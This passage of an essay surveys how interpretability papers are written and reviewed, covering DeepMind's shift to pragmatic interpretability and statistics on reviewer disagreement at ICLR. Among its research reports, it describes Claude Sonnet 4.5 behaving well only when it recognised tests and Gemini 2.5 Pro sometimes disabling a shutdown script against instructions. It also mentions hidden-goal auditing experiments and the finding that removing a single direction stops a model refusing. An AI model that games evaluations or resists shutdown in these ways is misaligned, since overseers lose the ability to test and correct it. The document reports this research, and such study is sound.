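| First | State something uncontroversial that places the paper in its field | Chat models refuse harmful requests |
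| Second | Point out a gap or problem | Researchers don't know what inside the model produces a refusal |
| Third | Give the main contribution | A single direction mediates refusal |
| Fourth (optional) | Clarify the claim and what would count as evidence | What "direction" and "mediates" mean |
| Next few | Give evidence or further claims, one idea each, with a concrete result if possible | Large effects in several models |
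| Last one or two | Explain why the paper matters and how strong the evidence is | Understanding a model's internals can lead to practical methods of controlling it |

The authors had to say exactly what was new, because researchers already knew that models represent many concepts as directions and that further training can easily stop a model from refusing. According to Nanda, the work was new because it showed that models represent refusal as a direction too, found much larger effects in more models than earlier attempts had, and put the finding to use cheaply. He calls it one of the first practical applications of interpretability, though "not quite for safety".

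The abstract also ends with a weaker claim than the IOI abstract does. Arditi and colleagues write that their work "showcases how" an understanding of a model's internals can be put to practical use, and one example is enough to support that. Wang and colleagues ended the IOI abstract by presenting a circuit in a small model as evidence about large models.

### The call for "actionable" work

Some researchers now want interpretability papers to give a practical reason to care about the work. Orgad and colleagues call interpretability work actionable if it produces insights that guide actions towards goals outside interpretability, such as a safer or more accurate model. They rate work on concreteness (how precisely a paper specifies the action) and validation (how well the action has been tested). They rate the IOI paper and ACDC low on both, but consider such groundwork essential for the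 field.

In the IOI paper, Wang and colleagues predicted from their circuit that GPT-2 small would make more mistakes if a sentence also repeated the right name. For a higher rating, they could have proposed a program that warns users about such sentences (a concrete action) and measured how many errors it caught (validation). They would also have had to compare it with a method that needs no circuit, such as warning users whenever the model gives its answer a low probability. If the simpler method caught as many errors, the circuit would have had no practical advantage in this use, even if it was accurate.

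Orgad and colleagues object to comparing interpretability methods only with each other, which they call "grading on a curve". They want authors to compare these methods with ordinary techniques such as prompting and further training. They cite AxBench, a benchmark on which those two techniques often outperformed interpretability methods at steering language models.

They present actionability as a yardstick and don't require every paper to be immediately useful. But their paper includes a checklist, and a reviewer with four papers to judge could easily treat it as a list of requirements.

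### Nanda's team changes direction

During 2025, Nanda's team at Google DeepMind gave up complete reverse-engineering of neural networks as its main goal. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published that December, the team explained that newer models behave in ways that are more worth studying, that progress towards full understanding had been disappointing, and that most existing techniques struggle with large models that reason at length and act on their own. It did not cite peer review as a reason for the change, which was one of the most prominent in the field.

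The team now looks for a "North Star", an intermediate goal that would help advanced AI turn out well, and a proxy task that researchers can test today to check their progress toward it. It then tries the simplest methods first.

Its main example is Anthropic's testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5 for misaligned behaviour. The measured rate was 0%, because the model had become much better at recognising tests and behaved well in them. Anthropic's researchers then calculated the difference between the model's activations on a prompt about being tested and a prompt about real use, and subtracted it while the model ran. The rate rose to about 8%. This steering vector, made from a single pair of prompts, worked better than anything based on sparse autoencoders, which the field had spent years developing.

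In another case, the team explained a model's behavior without needing to study its internals. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that was about to shut it down, even when the instructions asked it to allow the shutdown. The researchers read the model's written reasoning and concluded that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When they stated in the prompt that shutdown took priority, it always complied. Google DeepMind doesn't mind that such work hardly counts as mechanistic interpretability.

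In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk he gave the day after the announcement, Nanda added that he hadn't learned much in the first half of 2024, when the team was trying to make sparse autoencoders reproduce a model's activations more accurately. The team learned more once it tried them on tasks. The autoencoders were good at suggesting hypotheses nobody had thought of, but simpler tools did better when the researchers already knew which concept they were looking for.

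This programme leaves less room for the traditional case study. Google DeepMind holds projects on toy models and GPT-2 small to a higher standard, because it considers these models so different from today's leading models that studying them may only turn up quirks. A proxy task can be simple, though, such as predicting what an intervention will do and then checking. The IOI paper's test with repeated names would meet that condition, but the project would still need a convincing connection to some goal for future models.

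### Rewarding whatever moves the metric

In *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, Yogesh objects that understanding a model and improving a metric are separate achievements, and that a field that tries to reward both will end up rewarding only the metric gains. Researchers who work with a model's internals have to do extra work and then compete with people who skipped it. Projects survive if they beat simpler methods, whether or not anyone learned something about the model.

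Yogesh's example is a tool that uses one language model to describe another's activations in words. Its developers concede that its descriptions could include things the activations don't contain. Such a tool might raise the score on a monitoring task and still give people a false account of the monitored model's reasoning.

Google DeepMind anticipated part of this objection. It warns that a lie detector that catches only open admissions, such as "I should lie now", could do very well on a benchmark but miss strategic deception. It advises researchers to keep checking whether a task still tracks the real goal, and to replace the task if it doesn't.

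The team also argues that a task can test understanding directly. In one experiment, researchers trained a hidden goal into a model, and colleagues who didn't know the goal tried to find it. That seems a fair reply, since it is hard to identify a hidden goal without learning something true about the model. But the colleagues also received a dataset that included the suspicious training documents. The team admits that some solutions amounted to a sophisticated search through it, so even a well-designed task of this kind can be solved with a shortcut.

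Other critics worry more about curiosity. The team recommends limiting the time spent on open-ended exploration, then looking for a task that confirms the insight. It aims for two weeks in its own work but says the right length varies. A reader commented under the announcement that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world, especially before they had developed them. When asked for his view at a NeurIPS workshop, Bau told the story of Venetian glassmaking, as he recounts in *In Defense of Curiosity* (Bau, 2025). According to Orgad and colleagues, he argues that nobody can yet tell which techniques will turn out to be useful.

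The announcement contains some evidence for the critics. Jack Lindsey, who leads the Anthropic team behind the Sonnet work, supervised a project that began with the vague question of what a chatbot's "Assistant" character is. The researchers spent a month or two without a clear goal before they found a direction in the model's activations that seemed to represent that character. Google DeepMind concedes that the project might have gone nowhere if the researchers had started with a proxy task. It attributes Lindsey's success to unusually good judgement and early access to new models, and expects most readers to have neither. That may be true, but it would leave open-ended research mainly to people at a few companies. The DeepMind team does want some of the field to keep doing such work, though its members disagree about how much.

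### Would reviewers reward a stricter test?

Four days after the announcement, Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, defended the older goal in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). Gao compares the IOI circuit with circuits that Gao and colleagues found in models whose weights are mostly zeros. The IOI circuit has 26 attention heads with 64 channels each, or 1,664 channels, and leaves the MLPs unexplained. The newer circuits need only about half a dozen channels and neurons for behaviours of roughly similar complexity. Gao acknowledges that the comparison isn't quite fair, because the researchers trained the newer models to be easy to interpret. The replication that found a neat circuit for a nonsensical task is another reason for caution.

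Gao also describes an incentive problem in how people write case studies. The strictest tests researchers can think of give every existing method a score of zero, so authors have to use weaker ones. If they adopt a somewhat stricter test, their circuit may look no more impressive than earlier ones, and nobody wants to write that paper. For example, a new circuit that scored 60% under causal scrubbing might be a real advance on the IOI circuit, which scored 50% at best, but a reviewer who compared the new score with the IOI circuit's original 87% would think the new circuit was worse. Gao proposes that the field value rigour much more highly, which in practice means reviewers would have to consider how hard a test is before looking at the score.

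### Potts's reply to the sceptics

Sceptics outside the field often doubt that interpretability research is worth doing. Potts (2025) answers several of their arguments in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*. Some sceptics think neural networks are too complex to understand. Potts replies that people designed and built them, so they should be easier to study than living things, which biologists haven't given up on. Others say that interpretability never improves models, and he lists cases where it has. For example, the discovery of induction heads led to better state space models, an alternative to the transformer.

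His definition of interpretability is very broad, though. It includes informal and intuitive analysis of how networks learn, so he can credit interpretability with contributing to every major innovation in AI. This is a good argument against dismissing the field, but it doesn't help a reviewer decide whether a paper on a particular circuit is worth publishing.

Potts finds the objection about safety the hardest to answer. In 2025, OpenAI's GPT-4o became extremely flattering to users. People noticed this from its behaviour, and OpenAI fixed it by changing the later stages of training and the system prompt. As far as is publicly known, nobody found a circuit for the flattery or used one to fix it. Potts wrote in August 2025 that he still had no success story. Work on Sonnet 4.5 came closer soon afterwards, but it didn't involve a circuit either.

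His advice overlaps only partly with that of Nanda's team. He too wants researchers to study things people care about and produce more concrete improvements. But he also wants them to develop deeper theory and rely less on AI safety to justify their work, and he likes the field's "creative, chaotic" way of working. He points out that number theory seemed irrelevant until modern encryption. Such examples show that obscure research can become useful, but not how often, because nobody lists the obscure fields that stayed irrelevant.

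### What the changes cost

ICLR limits papers to nine pages, so each extra model, baseline or application takes space from the explanation of what the components do, which readers can't get from a benchmark. Nanda says that the grokking paper was "more like two papers", one on the algorithm and one on how it forms, and that he and his co-authors had to fit both into the page limit. Those two halves at least shared a theme, but a practical application that authors add to please reviewers may have no theme in common with the rest of the paper.

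Papers also take longer to write. Nanda recommends that researchers switch from experiments to writing a month before a conference deadline, and that they divide their time about equally between the abstract, the introduction, the figures and everything else. A month is a long time to spend writing up a project that might explain one behaviour in one model, but it isn't wasted, because few people will read past the abstract.

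The easiest changes are probably the best. Authors can narrow a claim or admit a limitation in a few sentences, and that would have met the best-documented objections to the IOI paper's wording. Requiring a practical use is the most demanding change because it affects which behaviours people study. For example, few people would look for a use for a circuit that adds modulo 113.

As a compromise, Nanda tells the people he supervises to spend most of a project doing the best science they can and to tailor the paper to reviewers only at the end. If the tailoring makes the paper noticeably worse, they can undo it before posting the public version. The preprint may therefore reflect the authors' views better than the conference version does.

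### A separate post, or a different venue

Conferences reward claims that authors can defend, and Nanda thinks that much of what researchers learn is lost as a result, such as hunches they can't prove, lists of what went wrong and advice for anyone repeating the experiment. He suggests putting this material in an appendix or an accompanying blog post. The Redwood researchers did so when they admitted in a separate post that they had looked for an easy task. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues previewed their findings in a forum post, *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*, in April 2024, before the full paper. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* partly introduces a paper on a new method and partly replies to Nanda and Gao.

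Such posts make the paper shorter and the authors' views easier to find, but they can also lead authors to leave frank admissions out of the paper entirely. A reviewer who reads only the submission won't learn, for example, that the authors chose an easy task, so anything that affects how far readers should trust a claim belongs in the paper as well.

Some authors choose a different venue. The refusal paper, for example, is listed at an ICML 2024 workshop on mechanistic interpretability, and workshops like this have reviewers who know the subject. Sharkey and colleagues published their long survey of open problems in the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*. Neither paper gives a reason for the choice, but a survey of a whole field would be hard to fit into a nine-page conference paper.

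Self-publication is the fastest route. The team's announcement, Gao's defence of full understanding and Bau's defence of curiosity all appeared online within nine days in December 2025, whereas authors who submitted to ICLR in September 2022 waited until January for a decision. Nanda finds academic papers frustrating to write and much prefers blog posts. He thinks that, at least in AI safety, work that people respect matters more than conference acceptances, but he recognises that his position allows him to think so. He says one or two first-author papers at a top conference can make a real difference for researchers at the start of their careers.

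## How reliable are the verdicts of peer review on these papers?

If one or two acceptances can affect a research career, it matters how much each depends on luck. Other reviewers might have decided differently about the same paper. Reviewers who agree can also be wrong. For example, ICML accepted two incompatible explanations of how small networks compose permutations.

### Would other reviewers have agreed?

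Nobody seems to have measured how well reviewers agree on interpretability papers alone, so the best figures are for ICLR as a whole. Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker (2026), in *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To*, analysed five years of its public ratings. At ICLR 2025, the initial ratings that two reviewers gave the same paper had a correlation of only 0.15, on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means that one rating gives no clue to the other. (This leaves out papers that their authors withdrew.)

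Averaging several reviews helps. If two single ratings have a correlation of $r$, the averages of two separate panels of $k$ reviewers should have a correlation of

$$\frac{kr}{1+(k-1)r}.$$

With four reviewers per panel and a correlation of $r = 0.15$ between individual reviewers' ratings, the expected correlation between two panels' average ratings is 0.41. In 2021, NeurIPS sent 882 papers to two independent committees, and their average scores had a correlation of 0.575. So an average rating carries information about a paper, but a second panel would rank many papers differently.

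Arbuzov and colleagues simulated conferences with as much reviewer disagreement as the real ones and accepted the top 32% of papers by average rating. When they reran the simulated 2025 conference with new reviewers, 54% of the accepted papers got in again, compared with 32% if acceptance were random. For ICLR 2027, only 47% got in again. They attribute most of the drop to having about three reviews per paper instead of four, and four rating levels instead of six.

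Between 2023 and 2025, reviewers' ratings of the same paper varied slightly less, but the ratings of different papers moved closer together. Clear accepts fell from 12.0% to 7.8% of all ratings, and by 2025 six ratings in ten were just above or just below the acceptance threshold. For a paper near the threshold, an ordinary difference of opinion decides the outcome, even when reviewers are careful.

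In these simulations, a paper's "quality" is whatever its reviewers' judgments have in common, so a paper that every reviewer misjudges in the same way counts as correctly judged. Arbuzov and colleagues also advocate a different reviewing system, which gives them a reason to make the current one look bad. But the ratings are public, and anyone can see the low agreement in them without a simulation.

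### An 8 and a 3 for the same paper

The closest thing to a sample of interpretability papers is a spreadsheet by Alice Rigg. Rigg skimmed about 4,000 titles from ICLR 2025, using keywords such as "mechanistic" and "sparse", and kept the papers that looked interesting. The spreadsheet lists the reviewers' ratings but no decisions. The selection is personal, and because the spreadsheet is undated, some ratings may predate the rebuttals.

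ICLR 2025 reviewers rated papers 1, 3, 5, 6, 8 or 10, where 5 is just below the acceptance threshold, 6 is just above it and 8 is a clear accept. Of the first 97 entries, 95 have ratings, though a few of those papers aren't about interpretability. For 20 of the 95, at least one reviewer gave an 8 or higher and another gave a 3 or lower. Only five papers got the same rating from all their reviewers, and that rating was either a 3 or a 5.

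Four of the papers are close to the subject of case studies. *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) returns to the network that adds by rotation and tries to explain rigorously how its MLP layer multiplies. *Mechanistic Insights*, a 36-page submission, follows circuits across different inputs and further training. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque and six co-authors, 2024) and *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues) look for signs of planning ahead in networks that play Sokoban, a puzzle game about pushing boxes onto targets.

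One way to measure disagreement, which Kargaran, Nikeghbal and colleagues (2025), in *Insights from the ICLR Peer Review and Rebuttal Process*, use, is to average the gap between ratings over every pair of reviewers:

$$\frac{1}{\binom{n}{2}}\sum_{i<j}|s_i - s_j|$$

Here $s_i$ is the rating from reviewer $i$ and $n$ is the number of reviewers. For ratings of 3, 8, 3 and 6, the six gaps are 5, 0, 3, 5, 2 and 3, so the average is 3.

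| Paper | Ratings | Mean | Average gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yip and colleagues, modular addition | 3, 8, 3, 6 | 5.0 | 3.0 |
| *Mechanistic Insights*, circuits | 3, 3, 8, 1 | 3.75 | 3.5 |
| Taufeeque, Sokoban | 5, 3, 3, 3 | 3.5 | 1.0 |
| Bush and colleagues, Sokoban | 6, 6, 6, 8 | 6.5 | 1.0 |

Before rebuttals, reviewers' scores for the same paper at ICLR 2025 typically differed by about 1.5 points, for accepted and rejected papers alike. Reviewers of the modular-addition and circuit papers therefore disagreed about twice as much as usual. The reviews would not open on OpenReview, so we can't tell whether the reviewers who gave the circuit paper an 8 and a 1 disagreed about its evidence or about the need for such a study.

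The reviewers of each Sokoban paper agreed with one another, but the two groups reached opposite conclusions. ICLR accepted the paper by Bush and colleagues as an oral presentation, as it did fewer than 2% of submissions that year. No ICLR decision was found for the paper by Taufeeque and colleagues, which appeared at an ICML workshop in 2024. The papers share an author, Adrià Garriga-Alonso, and the slides for the Bush paper cite the Taufeeque paper.

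The difference in verdicts may be fair, because the papers differ. Bush and colleagues claimed the first mechanistic evidence that agents trained without an explicit model of their world can learn to plan, and that their internal plans influence what they do. Taufeeque's abstract focuses more on the network itself, which solves hard levels unlike those it trained on and is small enough to make a good test subject. But having different reviewers could also explain part of the gap. ICLR 2026 later accepted a paper from the same line of work, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2026), which locates the network's future moves in particular channels of its memory.

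Rigg also rated how exciting the papers looked, on a scale of up to 3. These ratings are one more opinion, often formed on a quick look. *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* got 2.9 from Rigg and 3, 5, 3 and 3 from its reviewers. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* got 8, 6, 8, 6 and 5 from its reviewers, but Rigg wrote "Probably bad". In a note on a study of how transformers learn to search, Rigg complained that the work was still "toy and not generalizable" and added that "circuit analysis is so 2023". Readers inside the field evidently share some of the objections to case studies, and some are also tired of the genre.

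No final decision turned up either for the two papers whose reviewers disagreed most, and their average scores don't show whether they were accepted. According to Paper Copilot's *ICLR 2025 statistics*, accepted papers averaged 6.43 and rejected ones 4.77, but one paper was accepted with an average of 3.7 and another was rejected with 7.5. The paper by Yip and colleagues averaged 5, which was more typical of a rejection.

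### What changes a reviewer's mind

If reviewers disagree at first because some of them misread the paper, the rebuttal should help resolve the disagreement. Kargaran and colleagues saved ICLR's ratings when the reviews came out in 2024 and 2025 and compared them with the final ratings.

In 2025, 75% of ratings stayed the same after rebuttals, 23% rose and 1% fell. The most common changes were from 5 to 6, from 6 to 8 and from 3 to 5, so many of them took a paper across the acceptance threshold or made an accept clearer. ICLR accepted 56% of the papers whose average rating rose and 8% of those whose average stayed the same. Acceptance depends on a paper's rank because a conference can't accept every paper, and nearly a fifth of the papers in the top 30% before rebuttals had dropped out of it afterwards.

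The best predictors of a change in rating were the reviewer's own first rating and the other reviewers' ratings. Ratings were also more likely to rise when authors backed up their clarifications with evidence than when they offered a general defence. For a case study, this suggests that a new table of random controls would help more than a paragraph on why interpretability is important. But authors with good evidence probably also had better papers, and rebuttals weren't randomly assigned, so the study can't show how much the evidence itself helped.

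Many ratings rose within an hour of the reviews' release, so some changes can hardly have been responses to the authors. A reviewer who gave a 3 and then sees that everyone else gave a 6 or an 8 may reasonably wonder what they missed, or may just want to avoid an argument. Kargaran and colleagues can't separate these motives, because every reviewer could see the other reviews.

This matters most when one rating is well below the others, as with *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuits For Studying In-Context Learning*, another paper on Rigg's list, which received 3, 8, 6 and 6. Arbuzov and colleagues found that about three in ten of the papers that remained under consideration had a lone low review like this. Reviewers raised the low rating in about half of these cases. ICLR accepted 53% of the papers whose low rating was raised and 19% of the rest. The difference may partly reflect the quality of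 the papers, since a reviewer would be more willing to reconsider a stronger one.

At ICLR 2025, the correlation between two reviewers' scores for the same paper rose from 0.15 to 0.33 over the review process. Higher agreement does not necessarily mean more accurate verdicts. Arbuzov and colleagues repeated the score changes in a simulation in which reviewers learned nothing new about the papers and only shifted their ratings as real reviewers in their position had done. The correlation still rose to 0.26, but the share of accepted papers that belonged on the list fell from 61.3% to 57.7%. Because the number of places is fixed, each weaker paper that gets in because an accommodating reviewer raised its score displaces another paper.

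Real rebuttals do contain information, so the simulation probably makes the discussion look worse than it is. The 2021 NeurIPS experiment is stronger evidence against the discussion. If discussion mostly corrected errors, the two committees should have agreed more afterward, but the correlation between their scores rose only from 0.575 to 0.586.

### Reviews that read as if an AI wrote them

Those figures are for general conferences, where a reviewer of a circuit paper may come from another field. The Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop at ICML 2026 probably had more specialist reviewers, who ought to do better. It received 801 submissions, up from 143 at its first meeting two years earlier. Its program chairs, who are experts in the subject, recalled often reading an abstract three times without working out what it claimed.

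Pangram, a program that estimates how much of a text an AI wrote, checked every paper and review. It flagged 17% of the reviews as entirely AI-written and half as containing at least one AI-written passage. In 2024 it had flagged almost none.

Papers that Pangram classed as AI-written also got an average recommendation of 3.82 from reviews it flagged as entirely AI-written, compared with 3.08 from reviews that looked entirely human. The chairs then compared reviews of the same paper, using 24 AI-written papers that had at least one review of each kind. The AI-written reviews gave scores 1.38 points higher on average, so the gap can't be due to their being assigned better papers, although 24 papers is a small sample.

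Pangram measures style, so it can't distinguish a reviewer who read the paper closely and used a chatbot to tidy up their notes from one who uploaded the file to a chatbot and pasted in its answer. A flag also doesn't show that a paper's research is bad. The 17% figure comes from a workshop, which had its own reviewers and a lower standard for acceptance than the main conference, so it can't be used as an estimate for ICLR or NeurIPS.

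The final decisions suggest that the process still worked to some extent. The chairs accepted heavily AI-written papers much less often than others, and more than 90% of the papers they picked as spotlights had few or no flagged passages. A generous review from a chatbot doesn't seem to have been enough to get most of these AI-written papers accepted. But if a paper has only three or four reviews and one comes from a reviewer who read little or none of it, the chairs have less information for their decision.

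### Do accepted papers claim too much?

Even if all the reviewers were human, careful and in agreement, they would be judging a written document, and most of them would not have rerun the experiments. Two position papers from 2026 examine whether the claims in published interpretability research go beyond the evidence. Both have been read as signs that review is failing, so their methods should be examined closely.

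*Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) starts from computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder of causal questions. Evidence for one rung does not support a claim on a higher one.

| Rung | Question | Typical method | Typical wording |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Association | Do A and B go together? | train a simple classifier on the activations | "is decodable from" |
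| Intervention | Does changing A change B? | ablation, activation patching | "causally affects" |
| Counterfactual | For this input, would changing A have changed B? | causal scrubbing, proof that no other circuit would do | "encodes", "performs", "the circuit" |

For example, an author who has ablated some heads can write that doing so "degrades performance". Under this scheme, the claim that the heads "perform the IOI task" is one level stronger than the ablation supports.

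One study took 186 verbatim claims from 50 papers and assigned each a rung for its method and another for its wording. Of the claims that could be scored, 53.5% had wording on a higher rung than their method. The rate was highest for papers on circuit discovery, at 64% on average, and lowest for applied work, at 35%. This mismatch was no more common in abstracts than elsewhere, so a lack of space doesn't explain the strong wording.

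Claude Opus 4.5, a language model, rated the claims under human supervision. When the researchers ran the same model again with a single fixed prompt, the rate was 41.9%. They also had six other models rate every claim. Agreement on the wording was 0.56 by a standard measure, short of the researchers' target, set beforehand, of above 0.6. All seven models chose the same rung for the wording of only 34% of the claims. People checked 43 of the claims against the original papers and corrected 16% of the entries, mostly for small errors such as the wrong location.

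The rules for rating the wording are a bigger problem. They ignore hedges, so "may encode" gets the same rung as "encodes". Anyone who writes "the circuit" is put on the top rung, even if they only mean the circuit already under discussion and later say there may be others, which helps explain why circuit papers come out worst. The researchers' own checklist for authors contradicts the scheme, since it lists "X encodes Y" as a claim about association, the lowest rung. An author who followed that advice after training a classifier would still have counted as overclaiming by two rungs.

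Joshi and colleagues acknowledge most of this. When they excused claims that depended only on such conventions, the rate fell to 47%. They counted one paper as overclaiming because it said it had "fully" reverse-engineered an algorithm, although several groups had replicated its findings. They also ask readers not to cite the rate as evidence that the field's results are untrustworthy. It is better evidence that authors and readers don't agree on what words like "encodes" mean, which a reviewer could usefully point out in any particular paper.

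Their results also don't show whether peer review removes strong wording, leaves it alone or encourages it. The 50 papers included preprints and workshop papers as well as main-conference papers. The published breakdowns are by type of paper and by where a claim appears, with no separate rate for papers that reviewers had accepted.

### Ten papers and their unstated assumptions

Lin and Liu (2026) make a different complaint in *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*. An identification assumption is a condition that must hold for an experiment to support a causal claim. For example, activation patching can show that an attention head affects the answer. Concluding that a set of heads is the mechanism also requires assuming that no other route produces the answer, that patching doesn't activate parts of the network that are normally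 inactive, and that the metric captures the behaviour in question.

The last two conditions have caused trouble. Lin and Liu discuss work by Makelov and others showing that patching one direction in a model's activations can change its behaviour as expected even though the model doesn't normally use that direction, so an intervention can work when the explanation is wrong.

Lin and Liu looked through ten well-known papers for such assumptions. None had a section devoted to them, six discussed them in part, and four didn't state them. They also judged that five papers used a score such as faithfulness to support a causal claim without explaining why the score would justify it. They chose the ten papers by hand, one person did the coding, and two of the papers came from Anthropic's own website, not from a reviewed venue.

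The absence of a dedicated section isn't much of a finding, because no conference has asked for one. Whether authors tested their assumptions matters more, and here the audit is unfair to its main example. Lin and Liu record no test that could have counted against the IOI circuit. They also fault Wang and colleagues for not stating whether the circuit covers every route to the answer and for never considering parallel routes. But Wang and colleagues tested for this with their completeness criterion, reported that the circuit failed the hardest version of the test, and discovered the backup heads, which are a parallel route. Lin and Liu also say that Wang and colleagues patched 10 heads, when the circuit has 26.

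Lin and Liu extended the audit to 30 papers, with two people coding independently, and again reported no dedicated sections. But the coders saw only titles, abstracts and details such as the venue and year, which don't show whether a paper has a particular section. The coders agreed 57% of the time on whether papers disclosed their assumptions at least in part, which is not much better than chance given how often each coder used each label. Lin and Liu argue that this low agreement strengthens their case, since clear statements would have been easier to code, but they would presumably have treated high agreement as support too.

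The underlying argument is sound and doesn't depend on the counts. Two different algorithms can pass the same causal tests, as the experiments on XOR networks showed, so a high score can't by itself identify the mechanism. Lin and Liu want authors to say in the abstract whether a claim is causal, list the assumptions behind it, test or stress at least one, and explain what would follow if it failed. They want conferences to add these requirements to their submission checklists. Such a checklist would have given any reviewer of the IOI paper a natural place to ask whether the logit difference measured the stated task, as reviewer jy1a did without one.

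### Reviewing that never closes

Even with a checklist, review ends when the conference makes its decision. At ACL 2026, a computational linguistics conference, Lan and colleagues proposed continuing review after publication on a public platform. Researchers could post replications, failed attempts, small corrections and half-finished results about a paper, and anyone could comment or revise at any time.

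The platform would also host draft guidelines. A user might propose that every circuit paper should run a certain test, and link to the experiments that suggest it. Others would debate the proposal on the same page, and the guideline would change if a later result undermined it. Lan and colleagues want these guidelines to cover only the minimum that a good experiment needs, partly so that reviewers from outside the field have something to consult.

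The most ambitious part of the proposal is a record of what each claim depends on. If a claim about a circuit depends on a particular ablation, and somebody shows that the ablation is misleading, the system would mark the claim as doubtful and alert the people who follow it. AI agents would help trace these dependencies, and people would check their work. For the IOI circuit, such a record could have linked the 87% faithfulness score to the later results on unstable metrics, since many readers probably still see the score without them.

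Lan and colleagues warn against treating any of this as a definitive test of quality, because passing a checklist can give a study "a false sense of rigor". This is a real risk in interpretability, where authors can run a random control that is too easy to beat, or list three assumptions and test only the safest, and a hurried reviewer will see that each item has been completed. Lin and Liu concede that the sections they propose could also become a formality.

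Their motivating example, the dispute over permutation networks, supports the proposal only partly. Readers of the first paper could have seen on a shared page that another group disagreed, but the page would not have resolved the disagreement, which took a third group and a new explanation. The people who could contribute most also have little reason to do so, since checking someone else's result earns less credit than publishing a new one. Lan and colleagues hope that public portfolios of reviews and partial results would change that, but acknowledge that the platform has no active users yet. If it did attract users, it would have to deal with the kind of AI-written text that the workshop's chairs were trying to keep out.

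Arbuzov and colleagues instead propose screening papers before full review. Authors would rank short summaries of one another's papers, with twenty readers for each paper, and only the top-ranked papers would get full reviews. They estimate that this would take 57% as much expert time as giving every paper three full reviews. It could work badly for case studies, because their best evidence is often in the details of the experiments. A summary like "we explain how GPT-2 small picks a name" may not rank high enough for the paper to reach a reviewer who would look at those details.

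Chan's account of how reviewer jy1a caught real errors in the IOI paper is the best evidence that ordinary peer review can already catch some errors. But it is a single case, and Chan may have written about it because the review was so impressive. The reviewer could also find these errors by reading closely, whereas uncovering the flaws in the first account of the permutation networks took new experiments.

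But this case shows that a review can be useful whatever its rating, even if reviewers' ratings correlate weakly. jy1a's objections made the paper more accurate, even though ICLR accepted it. An acceptance listed on a CV doesn't show those objections, but anyone can still read in the reviews what was wrong with the paper.
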